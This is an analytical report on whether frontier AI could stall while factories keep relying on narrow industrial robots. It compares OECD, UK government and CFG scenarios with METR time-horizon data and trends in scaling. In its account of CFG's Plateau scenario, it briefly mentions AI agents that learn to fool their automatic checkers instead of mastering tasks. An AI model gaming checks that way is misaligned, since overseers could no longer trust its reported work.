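# Could AI stall at low capability while factories depend on simple robots?

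## What would it mean for AI to stall while factories run on simple robots?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved rapidly over the past decade, and forecasters disagree about whether it will continue to do so. It could stall, meaning that even the best systems would hardly improve for years. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. These robots typically repeat one task in a place that engineers have set up for them. The forecasting question is whether AI could stall early and stay stalled for years while factories still depend on robots with narrow skills.

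The claim that AI stalls is separate from the claim that factories run on simple robots. AI could keep getting better at desk work while robots stay much as they are, or robots could improve while chatbots and coding systems do not.

### One job and four kinds of robot

At a work station in a car suspension plant, for example, a bin arrives with brackets, bushings and clips jumbled together. A worker picks out the right parts, turns each one the right way round, fits it into a steel frame and pushes until it seats. A new worker can learn this in a morning.

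A programmed arm cannot do the job as it stands. It follows a path that an engineer taught it, so every part has to be in a known position and facing a known way. The factory must add trays, feeders and clamps that do the sorting, or pay someone to load the tray. The arm can then repeat the fitting all day, perhaps faster than any worker. But if somebody knocks the tray a few centimetres out of place, the gripper misses the part.

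A camera-guided arm can cope with the displaced tray because its software finds a part, works out a grip and corrects the arm's path. It may manage much of the picking if its engineers prepared it for those kinds of parts and the parts don't tangle or slip. Fitting is harder, because a camera helps little once the gripper hides the hole and the part starts to jam. The factory would probably let the arm pick and leave the fitting to a person or a purpose-built press. When the product changes, engineers adjust the software and perhaps the gripper.

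An adaptive robot can carry out the whole sequence, and it keeps working when the light changes, the bin is fuller than usual or a bracket comes from another supplier. It may be slower than the worker, and it may still fail on a part it has never handled.

A general robot operator can take on a new factory job about as easily as a human worker can. A supervisor can show it a station in the morning and move it to packing in the afternoon. If parts arrive bent, it stops and tells someone.

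Here, "simple robot" means either of the first two machines, which do a narrow set of tasks in a controlled setting and need new engineering or training for each new task. "Simple" refers to breadth of skill, so a simple robot can still be very fast and very exact. All four machines could count as industrial robots, since the IFR follows the international standard in counting any "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that moves in three or more axes. "Reprogrammable" is a weaker property than "adaptable", because somebody still has to do the reprogramming. Skild AI, which develops general-purpose robot software, says today's robots are typically programmed for a single repetitive task and take a lot of engineering time to change, according to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*. Skild sells software meant to solve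 this problem, so it has reason to emphasize it, but the description fits the first two machines at the parts bin.

BCG's *Physical AI* sorts robots into three groups by how they get their skills. Rule-based robots depend on hand-written code, training-based robots practise in simulation, and context-based robots run on robot foundation models. These models are large neural networks, trained on data from many tasks and often many robots, that turn images and instructions into movements. BCG claims that context-based robots will need neither coding nor training for a new task, and it expects the breakthrough applications in the coming years. The ladder at the parts bin instead sorts robots by what they can do, so the two classifications can differ. For example, a robot that learned one insertion through a million simulated attempts is training-based, but it is still a simple robot if it needs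 another million to learn the next insertion.

Appearance is also a poor guide to a robot's ability. BCG's *How Physical AI Is Reshaping Robotics Today* (2026) warns that a human-like body suggests general ability even when the robot's perception and handling skills are narrow. A humanoid that only moves totes between shelves is still a simple robot.

In a real case similar to the suspension plant, the robot software company Autonomique (2026) reported that a two-armed robot on wheels had done precise multi-part assembly for F&P Mfg., a Canadian maker of chassis and suspension components. The work began as a paid pilot in autumn 2025 and was moving toward a live production line in June 2026. This is the company's own account of one customer, but it suggests that the boundary between simple and adaptive robots now matters for jobs that factories are trying to automate, not only for laboratory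 work.

### The OECD's capability levels

We need a scale to judge whether robots have "stayed simple" until 2030. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published one that rates AI on nine abilities, such as language and vision, in five levels. The two most relevant here are physical manipulation, which covers handling objects, and robotic intelligence, which covers acting independently in a physical setting by combining perception, movement and decisions.

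Level 1 covers problems that engineers have solved, and level 5 is roughly human ability. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. A single impressive demonstration therefore does not raise the score. The descriptions of levels 2, 3 and 5 are roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
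|---|---|---|
| 2 | Handles varied shapes placed at random within a set region, with low to moderate clutter. Slippery or elastic materials, precise rotation and tight spots cause trouble. Example: material handling in a controlled factory. | Carries out predefined tasks in partly structured places and copes with some change in layout or object position. Example: fruit picking. |
| 3 | Picks target objects out of moderate clutter, including reflective or low-friction ones. Can apply force under instruction, without much adaptation. May fall behind when deadlines are tight. Example: setting a table. | Carries out multi-step tasks with loosely defined parts, despite changes in lighting, weather or object type. Works with people. Example: helping to assemble furniture. |
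| 5 | Matches a skilled person in precision, speed and adaptability, in any environment. Example: helping someone to dress. | Performs many complex tasks in unstructured places, clarifies vague instructions and learns from experience. Example: home assistance for people with disabilities. |

The OECD put the state of the art at level 2 on both scales. Level 2 in manipulation closely matches the camera-guided arm, including its difficulty sliding an object into a tight spot. Level 3 corresponds to the adaptive robot. A general robot operator would come close to level 5, though a factory wouldn't need some of the abilities at that level, such as search and rescue.

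Many working robots are less capable than the state of the art. The OECD gives basic automated assembly in factories as an example of level 1 robotic intelligence, and it places most industrial vision systems, such as those for inspection, at level 1 on its vision scale. So factories depend on simple robots today under any interpretation, but it is unclear how long they will continue to.

The scale is useful but rough. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed it, and 25 researchers reviewed it in late 2024. The ratings relied on expert judgement where formal tests were missing, which was often the case for robots. The review of manipulation found 11 benchmark tasks at the lower levels and none that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. Each level is also wide, so robots could improve a good deal without leaving level 2. The experts finalised their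 ratings in November 2024, almost two years ago. The OECD still labels the indicators a beta version, and it planned a first update for the start of 2026.

### What counts as a stall, and from when

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date. In a stall, or plateau, frontier capability hardly rises for years. The cause could be a technical limit, a collapse in investment or a law. In a slowdown, capability still rises, but more slowly. Diffusion is the spread of existing technology through firms and workplaces, and it can continue during a stall. For example, a factory that installs its first camera-guided arm in 2029 gains a great deal, even though the technology is old by then.

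Official scenarios also treat AI capability and adoption separately. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists adoption as a separate uncertainty, and in its weakest path for capability, progress slows but does not stop. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), includes a true stall as one of four plausible futures. In that scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, while firms continue to adopt them and build applications.

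"Low capability" is vague unless it is tied to a date. Hobbs and colleagues, working from evidence up to October 2025, measured capability partly by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For their stall scenario, they assumed that time horizons at a 50% success rate would double once more from the estimates of the time and then stop growing, which puts the plateau for software engineering at four-hour tasks. Frontier systems of 2026 already complete longer ones. A forecast of a stall at the 2025 level has therefore failed for software, unless developers withdraw what they have built, but a forecast of a stall at the late-2026 level could still prove correct. The later stall would also lead to a different world, because factories would have years to absorb everything the 2026 systems can do.

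On paper, the date has so far mattered less for robots. Hobbs and colleagues kept robots' level 2 scores from late 2024 unchanged in their 2030 stall scenario. In that scenario, AI's time horizon is three minutes for controlling a simulated robot arm and four hours for software. People could reasonably disagree about whether such AI has "low capability", depending on which of these tasks they consider.

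### Four possible factories

Each of the two claims can be true or false, which gives four outcomes. In the table, "become adaptive" means that adaptive robots do a substantial share of jobs like the parts bin example. Factories can meet this definition and still use older machines. The World Economic Forum expects rule-based, training-based and context-based robots to work side by side even in the factories it presents as a goal.

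| | Factory robots stay simple | Factory robots become adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI stalls** | Existing software and prepared robot stations spread. People still fit the mixed parts. Nearest OECD case: "Progress Stalls". | Office software stays at its old level, while robots trained on physical work take over the bin. No exact OECD case. |
| **Frontier AI advances** | AI designs, plans and writes code. People still fit the mixed parts. Nearest OECD case: "Digital-Only AI". | AI plans the work and robots carry out much of it. Nearest OECD case: "Progress Continues". |

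The factory in the upper left still changes as managers buy more arms, more cameras and better scheduling software. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes a plateau in which AI settles into useful but narrow applications and smaller, cheaper models run on local machines. In a factory, such a model might spot a worn tool or answer a technician's question without an internet connection. In the stall that Hobbs and colleagues describe, robots can even work in more complex settings after extensive training and testing for each one. But the factory still has no machine that can take over the work at the bin without a project to prepare for it.

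In the upper right, engineers have found a way to improve robots without better frontier AI. The plant's planning software is about as good as it was in 2026 and makes the same errors, but the plant no longer needs a person at the bin. The nearest published case is the OECD variant called "Simple Robots". Despite the name, its robots are adaptive in the sense used here, because they reach level 3 on both scales and complete multi-step tasks amid clutter and changing light. The variant is also part of the OECD's slowdown scenario, so frontier AI still improves slowly in it.

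In the lower-left factory, software lays out the line, negotiates with suppliers and redesigns a bracket overnight, but in the morning a person pushes the new bracket into the frame by hand. In the OECD's "Digital-Only AI" variant, problem solving reaches level 4 while manipulation and robotic intelligence remain at level 2. This category is not sharply defined, however, because what makes a robot simple is that each new task needs fresh engineering. If AI could do that engineering in minutes, a plant full of simple arms might behave much like an adaptive one.

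In the lower right, the robots at the bin are adaptive and the software that directs them keeps improving. Even here, robots reach only level 3 by 2030 in the OECD's central case, so the factory still employs people for awkward jobs and work at full line speed.

Only the upper-left cell, where AI stalls and robots stay simple, matches the full question, and evidence for one half does not establish the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster gives a stall a 20% chance and thinks robots would stay simple in 75% of worlds with a stall and 50% of worlds without one. The probability of both a stall and simple robots is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. The total probability of simple robots is 15% plus 0.80 × 0.50, or 55%. This forecaster expects simple robots but doubts that AI will stall, and a report of robots failing on a production line should change the 55% estimate far more than the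 15% one.

### The three assumptions

For the upper-left factory to last, frontier AI has to stop improving altogether, because even small yearly gains add up. Hobbs and colleagues concede, against their own stall scenario, that some improvement is still likely even if larger models and more training help less than developers hope.

For this scenario to hold, robots must also not improve in other ways. They can learn from data that isn't used to train chatbots, such as practice in simulation or recordings of people controlling robots remotely. Better hands and touch sensors could also help. Skild expects its partnerships with two makers of robot arms, ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, to bring in more training data from machines at work. A stall in language models might barely slow robots' progress if their skill depends mainly on such data, but the two would tend to stall together if robots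 get most of their understanding from frontier models.

The last assumption is that better robots, if somebody builds them, do not spread. A robot that succeeds at one plant changes little elsewhere if it costs too much, breaks down too often or takes a year to install. The robot industry expects AI to spread fairly quickly. Home of Welding's *AI in robotics*, a trade-press summary of an IFR position paper, gives a forecast of wide adoption across robot applications within five to ten years. That forecast covers AI of any kind, including software that merely helps a simple arm see, so it could come true without adaptive robots. But a stall at the frontier would not by itself slow the spread of adaptive robots. If they already work reliably on a few lines when the stall begins, other factories can keep copying them while it lasts.

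## What do the published stagnation scenarios say?

The OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues describes an AI stall in unusual detail. It presents four scenarios for 2030. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems hardly improve after 2025. In "Progress Slows", they improve in smaller steps. In "Progress Continues", AI advances about as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025, and in "Progress Accelerates", it equals or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work. Robots stay at their present level in both "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows".

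### Nine experts and no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine experts and used standard foresight methods, such as scanning for early signs of change and mapping what drives a trend. They also extrapolated past trends to 2030 to make the scenarios more concrete. They revised the drafts after a review by the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The paper gives their views rather than the OECD's official position, but their work also informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks.

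The interviewees included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Hiroshi Ishiguro, who directs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University. Eight of the nine work at universities, and the ninth at the UK's AI Security Institute. None represents a robot maker or a manufacturer, which matters when applying the paper to factories. The interviewers asked what AI would reliably do by 2030, what it would still fail at, and whether different abilities would improve together. The experts expected physical skills to improve more slowly than language or mathematics, because robots lack training data and AI has trouble connecting what it has learned to the physical world. They still thought fast progress was possible.

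The paper describes the uncertainty as too great to assign probabilities, so one stall among four scenarios doesn't mean a 25% chance of a stall. The OECD presents the set as a baseline for analysing later developments. The interviews give a rough indication of what a small group of experts expected. Their descriptions of AI in 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though some of them also found a halt plausible.

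### What would cause a stall or a slowdown

In Progress Stalls, the methods behind recent gains reach hard limits soon after 2025. Making models larger might stop making them more capable, or training them in step-by-step reasoning might stop helping. Developers might run out of data or computing power (compute), or investors might withdraw. No new invention restarts progress as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, did after 2017. Public caution or government policy could also stop progress even if the technology still had room to improve.

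Hobbs and colleagues compare this future to passenger aircraft. Aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Air travel kept growing even though planes got no faster, just as AI could keep spreading through firms during a stall. But the limit on aircraft speed comes from well-understood physics. Hobbs and colleagues list several places where AI might meet a limit, but they don't show that any of them is a barrier of that kind.

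The paper gives these reasons to take a stall seriously:

- Making models larger already seemed to bring smaller gains than developers had hoped.
- Reasoning training helped most in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and it might not help much elsewhere.
- Compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold a year. That pace could end around 2026, when this training would use most of the compute available.
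- New algorithms might stop arriving, as in earlier AI "winters".
- AI might fail to make software developers and the wider economy much more productive.

The main argument against a stall is that algorithms have improved steadily for a long time. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months. A true stall would require these improvements to stop too.

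In Progress Slows, developers have already made the easy discoveries, and each further gain costs more. The scenario uses antibiotics as a comparison. Researchers found many new ones between the 1940s and the 1960s, and then discoveries slowed because the existing methods had already turned up the easy ones. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so investors might eventually refuse to pay for the next step. AI-generated text on the web could also make training data worse.

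Hobbs and colleagues point out that a slowdown may not happen, because developers are spending heavily on specialised training and another invention as important as the transformer could plausibly arrive within five years. The five highest-spending US companies were also forecast to invest a total of $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, though Hobbs and colleagues add that some of this money may pay for serving customers rather than building better models.

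Most of the arguments for a stall seem to me to fit a slowdown better. Smaller gains from scale, more expensive inputs and fewer new ideas would all slow progress, but none would obviously stop it. A stall would probably need several of these problems at once, or a sudden event such as a collapse in funding or a ban.

### What happens to robots in each future

The table shows the two physical scores on the OECD's five-level scale for each main scenario and for two variants, with problem solving included for comparison.

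| OECD future for 2030 | Problem solving | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (late 2024) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Stalls | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "Simple Robots", a variant of Progress Slows | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| "Digital-Only AI", a variant of Progress Continues | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 4 | 4 |

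Progress Stalls and Progress Slows have the same physical scores, but a factory manager would notice the difference. Robots barely change in Progress Stalls, while in Progress Slows they improve by less than a full level and take on more complex and changeable work inside controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories. Under Progress Slows, the camera-guided arm at the suspension plant might cope with a fuller bin and a wider range of brackets, but engineers would still have to prepare it for each new product.

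Despite its name, the "Simple Robots" variant has robots that are better than today's. Hobbs and colleagues imagine new inventions that give the robots some of the flexibility that language models already have with words.

The "Digital-Only AI" scenario has simple robots but no stall. Language, creativity, knowledge, problem solving and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own reasoning) all reach level 4, while physical skills fall even further behind than they are now. Vision stays at level 3, since interpreting a messy real scene is part of the same difficulty that holds back physical skills.

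The paper has four main scenarios and eight variants, for a total of 12 futures. Robots stay at level 2 in six of them, and only three of those six involve a stall. These counts aren't probabilities, because the paper uses the variants to illustrate different possibilities, but it does include simple robots in a wide range of worlds.

In their main scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues also assumed that different abilities would keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. This assumption is why robots stall in the scenarios when the frontier stalls. The paper doesn't provide separate evidence that a stall in language models would hold robots back.

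### How far could a simulated robot arm get by 2030?

Hobbs and colleagues also estimated time horizons for 2030. For robots, they used data from METR, a research organisation that had converted results from several kinds of test into time horizons. They chose tasks in which AI controls a simulated arm by vision. The horizon for these tasks was 1.8 minutes at a 50% success rate and was doubling about every six months.

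Each scenario applies a different rule to that starting point. The calculated values below assume 60 months of growth, from mid-2025 to mid-2030.

| Scenario | Rule | Calculated horizon | Published horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then no growth | 3.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 70 minutes | 1 hour |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every six months | 31 hours | 2 days |

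The published values for the stall and the slowdown appear to be rounded down. The two-day value is harder to reproduce. It requires either a slightly earlier starting date or a doubling time of about 5.6 months, which the paper might have rounded to six. A "day" here means 24 hours of work, since the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Two days is 48 hours of human labour, or six eight-hour shifts.

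The slowdown rule needs a little more mathematics. If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 1.3T, the third takes 1.69T, and so on. Adding these up, n doublings take

T × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3.

With T at six months, five doublings take about 54 months, and the sixth takes another 22 months. To find the horizon after a time t, set the sum equal to t and rearrange:

1.3ⁿ = 1 + 0.3t/T.

The horizon has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ. Since 2 is about 1.3 to the power 2.64, this factor is

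2ⁿ = (1 + 0.3t/T)^2.64.

After 60 months the bracket equals 4, and 4 to the power 2.64 is about 39. Multiplying by 1.8 minutes gives 70 minutes.

This is a power law, which grows much more slowly than an exponential in the long run but never reaches a ceiling, so Progress Slows describes a slowdown rather than a delayed stall. If the same rule continued until mid-2035, the horizon would be about five hours.

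The result also depends heavily on the 30% figure. If each doubling took 20% longer than the last, the horizon in 2030 would be about two hours; at 50%, it would be about 40 minutes. The paper describes its projections as illustrative, so the gaps among three minutes, one hour and two days mostly show how much small differences in growth rates matter over five years.

### Why a simulated arm tells us little about a production line

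A 50% success rate is far too low for a factory. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that horizons at an 80% success rate would be five to ten times shorter, if current relationships hold. The one-hour horizon would fall to between 6 and 12 minutes, and the arm would still fail one time in five. If the suspension plant fits one bracket a minute, even a robot with a 99% success rate would make about five mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and each one might stop the line or let a faulty part through.

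Task length is also a poor measure of what makes factory work hard. A worker can fit a bracket in less than a minute, so a horizon of 1.8 minutes is already long enough for that job. The hard part is doing it thousands of times with parts that tangle, slip or arrive slightly bent. A longer horizon would help a robot with long sequences of steps, such as changing over a whole station, but it wouldn't necessarily make each step more reliable.

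Horizons in one area are also a poor guide to horizons in another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends across areas but very different absolute levels. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example from ordinary computer use. People solved about 73% of the tasks in one test and typically needed less than two minutes, while the best AI systems at the time solved a little over 40%. Those systems could already search texts that would take a person days to read.

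Simulation also differs from reality. A simulator has to approximate friction, bending and contact, which cause the trouble when a part jams in a hole. Hobbs and colleagues recognise this problem in Progress Slows, where AI handles longer and more complex physical tasks in simulation but has trouble transferring that skill to real places. The simulated arm's horizon grows almost 40-fold, but both physical scores stay at level 2.

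The paper's only time horizon from the physical world is for driving. Tesla's driver-assistance software could go 93 minutes without human intervention, and that time was doubling about every 20 months, compared with every six months for the simulated arm. If the arm's horizon also doubled every 20 months, it would reach only about 14 minutes by mid-2030. This is a reason to doubt that real robots will improve as quickly as simulated ones, but it isn't a forecast, because driving differs from handling parts in many ways.

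The software estimate, by contrast, already looks too low. The same calculation started at 137 minutes for software, and even Progress Continues implied only about four or five hours by early 2026. The UK government cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026. METR has changed its tasks since the earlier measurement, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still puts the long-run doubling time for software at about seven months with the new tasks, so the change probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

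The main stall scenario's four-hour limit has proved wrong, but other versions of an early stall remain possible. In a variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets better at coding and mathematics while its other abilities level off. In another, "Simple AI Agents", systems become better at checking their own progress and can do more complex software work. Robots stay at level 2 in both. Someone who expects an early stall could argue that 2026 looks like one of these variants. To test that argument, we would need to know whether the gains in software have spread to other kinds of work.

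### A plateau that begins in 2026

The second stagnation scenario is "Plateau", one of five in CFG's *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations. Its story begins in mid-2025, and progress levels off during 2026. It relies on these assumptions:

- AI has used up the high-quality data on the internet, and artificial data is expensive and doesn't help much.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, lose track of long jobs. Developers train them with automatic checkers, and the agents learn to fool the checkers instead of mastering the task.
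- Firms need years to fit AI into complex work.
- Trade tensions and disappointing results drive investors away.

CFG's scenario requires data, training methods, adoption and funding all to go badly together, which is more demanding than the OECD's Progress Stalls, where any one of several causes could be enough. But the problems in CFG's scenario could reinforce one another. For example, slow adoption would reduce revenue, which would make it harder to pay for new training methods.

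In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt to restart progress, with a training run that uses five times as much compute as any public model. The scenario has two endings. In "A bright winter", the new system is only slightly better, AI share prices crash, and by 2029 people have settled into using cheap and familiar tools. In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds, rivals soon match the new system, and hackers misuse an openly released version. Only "A bright winter" describes the kind of stall this report is about, because the plateau in the second ending lasts just a year or so.

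The Plateau scenario has no factories or robots. Its examples come from accounting, game development, online shopping, education and medicine. It comes closest to physical work when it describes models that wrongly claim bowling balls float, and researchers who fear that teaching AI about the real world will take even larger datasets. If they were right, robots would probably stay simple too. Factories would also share the problem with checkers, because somebody would have to build a reliable test of whether each clip had seated properly. These are inferences from the scenario that CFG doesn't make.

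Several of CFG's dated predictions can now be checked. CFG predicted that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. This looks broadly right, since the UK government wrote in June 2026 that AI had already transformed software development. CFG also predicted that funding for large data centres would become harder to find by early 2026, and that there would be a general shortage of investment by the end of the year. The UK government instead describes a large expansion, with capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubling between 2023 and 2025. At least in software, the 12-hour horizon also counts against CFG's claim that agents would keep losing track of long jobs.

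CFG also expected the largest public models of mid-2026 to use well over 10²⁷ computing operations in training, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4. This is harder to check because companies don't always publish the number. Hobbs and colleagues note, for example, that the compute behind GPT-5 is unknown.

Events in 2026 have undermined the timing in CFG's story, but its mechanism could still prove right later. Data could run short, and agents could learn to cheat their checkers.

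### A slowdown that begins after 2028

The turning point comes later in the UK government's "Slow Burn" scenario, where AI advances until 2028 and then slows because of limited compute, weaknesses in current model designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. The AI market falls in the same year, which briefly slows the economy, and developers shift from pure software advances to industrial expansion and products based on existing models.

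The Government Office for Science developed the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The method comes from an earlier set in 2023, for which officials combined the extreme outcomes of five major uncertainties into 32 possible futures. They removed the combinations that made no sense, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 update separated job losses from adoption, bringing the uncertainties to six, and rewrote all the stories. The scenarios were chosen to challenge policymakers and come with no estimates of how likely each one is.

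AI still improves in Slow Burn, even though the scenario scores only 1 out of 5 for capability. The UK government defines that score as AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in cybersecurity and does well-defined tasks about as well as a competent assistant. It struggles with open-ended work and sometimes needs people to step in.

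Robots are much more limited in this scenario. In 2030 they do specific, repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories, where the work needs precision but little adaptability. This is close to this report's definition of a simple robot. The scenario therefore combines strong digital AI with simple factory robots. For a factory, it is more like the OECD's Digital-Only AI scenario than the OECD's stall scenario.

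The same description of robots appears in another UK scenario, "Open Frontier", where conflict between countries disrupts the supply of chips and slows AI after 2028. In the two scenarios where rapid progress continues, robots adapt to changing conditions and work with people, although they remain uncommon outside industry. Like the main scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues, the UK scenarios link better robots to more capable frontier AI. They do not explain why slower progress in software would keep robots simple, or what would happen if robot makers made progress without advances in frontier AI.

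Adoption is also slow in Slow Burn. AI use is concentrated in finance, technology, professional services and life sciences, and worries about reliability and legal liability limit how much freedom firms give it. Manufacturing isn't among the leading sectors. A factory in this world might have excellent planning software and still use it only for advice. The authors acknowledge that adoption might not track capability, so a firm in a more advanced world might be just as cautious.

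Events in 2026 cannot confirm or refute a slowdown that starts in 2028. Hobbs and colleagues also allow for a later turning point, such as rapid AI progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. A late slowdown or stall might not be permanent. The UK government suggests that developers in its Slow Burn scenario would keep looking for new model designs after 2030, and that a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions unprepared.

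## What could stop AI progress, and has it happened?

The forecast that AI would stall at its 2025 level has already proved wrong for software, but AI could still stall later. Larger training runs could stop producing better models, reasoning training could fail to carry over to new kinds of work, or data, chips, power or money could run short. Developers or governments could also choose to stop AI development. Most of these causes would slow AI down long before they stopped it.

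### Results since 2025

The OECD's stall scenario stops at four-hour software tasks. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its measurements in February 2026 and, after correcting a calculation error in March, put it at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours.

The warning follows from the method, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each one, and METR fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success, P, falls as the human time t grows:

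P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, because P equals one half when t equals h. To find h, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where the curve crosses 50%.

The errors in these figures are large, but not large enough to make them consistent with a four-hour limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 12 hours by 2.3 still gives more than five hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, so progress through that range was easier than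 it looked. But METR's assumption about how difficulty increases with task length holds up fairly well for longer tasks, including those between four and 16 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is broader than METR's set of tasks. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch has measured since September 2024.

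*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding.

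Together, these results show that AI has not stalled at its 2025 level on digital work with checkable answers. None of them involves a physical robot, and they don't rule out a later plateau. METR has seen no sign of slowing growth, but it points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. Small changes in the data so far can greatly change the ceiling of an S-shaped curve fitted to it.

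### Smaller gains from larger training runs

Developers give a language model its basic abilities through pretraining, in which they adjust a neural network to reduce its errors in predicting text. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by a roughly constant amount, so returns diminish from the start, but they don't suddenly stop at a particular size.

Better algorithms make up for part of the rising cost. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, last updated in October 2026, estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year while better algorithms have made each unit go three times as far. Multiplied together, they give twelvefold growth in "effective" compute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that does almost all mental work better than people. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that urges people to work on AI risks.)

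Many observers thought in 2024 that larger models were bringing disappointing gains, and some later found the steps from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. 80,000 Hours agrees that pretraining has grown more slowly since then, but attributes this to developers finding better uses for the compute, chiefly reasoning training. It also points to Anthropic's Mythos, which scored well above the trend on a combination of tests, and says the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. If that is right, larger runs were still producing gains in 2026, but Anthropic has not published the run's size, so the explanation rests on inference by outsiders.

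### Reasoning training that stays in mathematics and code

In reasoning training, a model works through a problem in writing, a computer checks the answer, and the developers adjust the model to make the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This training quickly improved results. On a set of science questions that most people without a relevant PhD get wrong, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, answered 70% correctly a year later. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of a mathematics test that Epoch AI designed to remain too hard for AI.

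Part of this speed was temporary. Reasoning training used a tiny share of training compute in 2024, so developers could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. 80,000 Hours says reasoning training now uses more than half, which means it can grow only about as fast as the total. Hobbs and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect trouble around 2026. It is a good argument for a slowdown, but measured trends don't yet show one.

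A bigger worry is that most work can't be checked quickly and automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's researchers used AI agents in 2026, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

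Real work also looks much harder for AI than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used company data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. An expert in the same field might need a tenth of the time, but that explains at most a tenfold gap.

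By one measure, agents are improving quickly at this work, which would make their low starting point matter less. OpenAI estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at March's success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

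Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability between June and October. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks but still fail at a persistent share of short ones. An office can often tolerate these failures because someone can check the work and ask for another attempt, but they would be a more serious problem on a production line.

Reasoning skills seem to carry over a little to other fields. 80,000 Hours says o1 improved at legal reasoning without apparent training in law. Developers can also use AI to grade answers that a simple program can't check, because judging a business plan is easier than writing one. But this works only if AI judges well, and METR's models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

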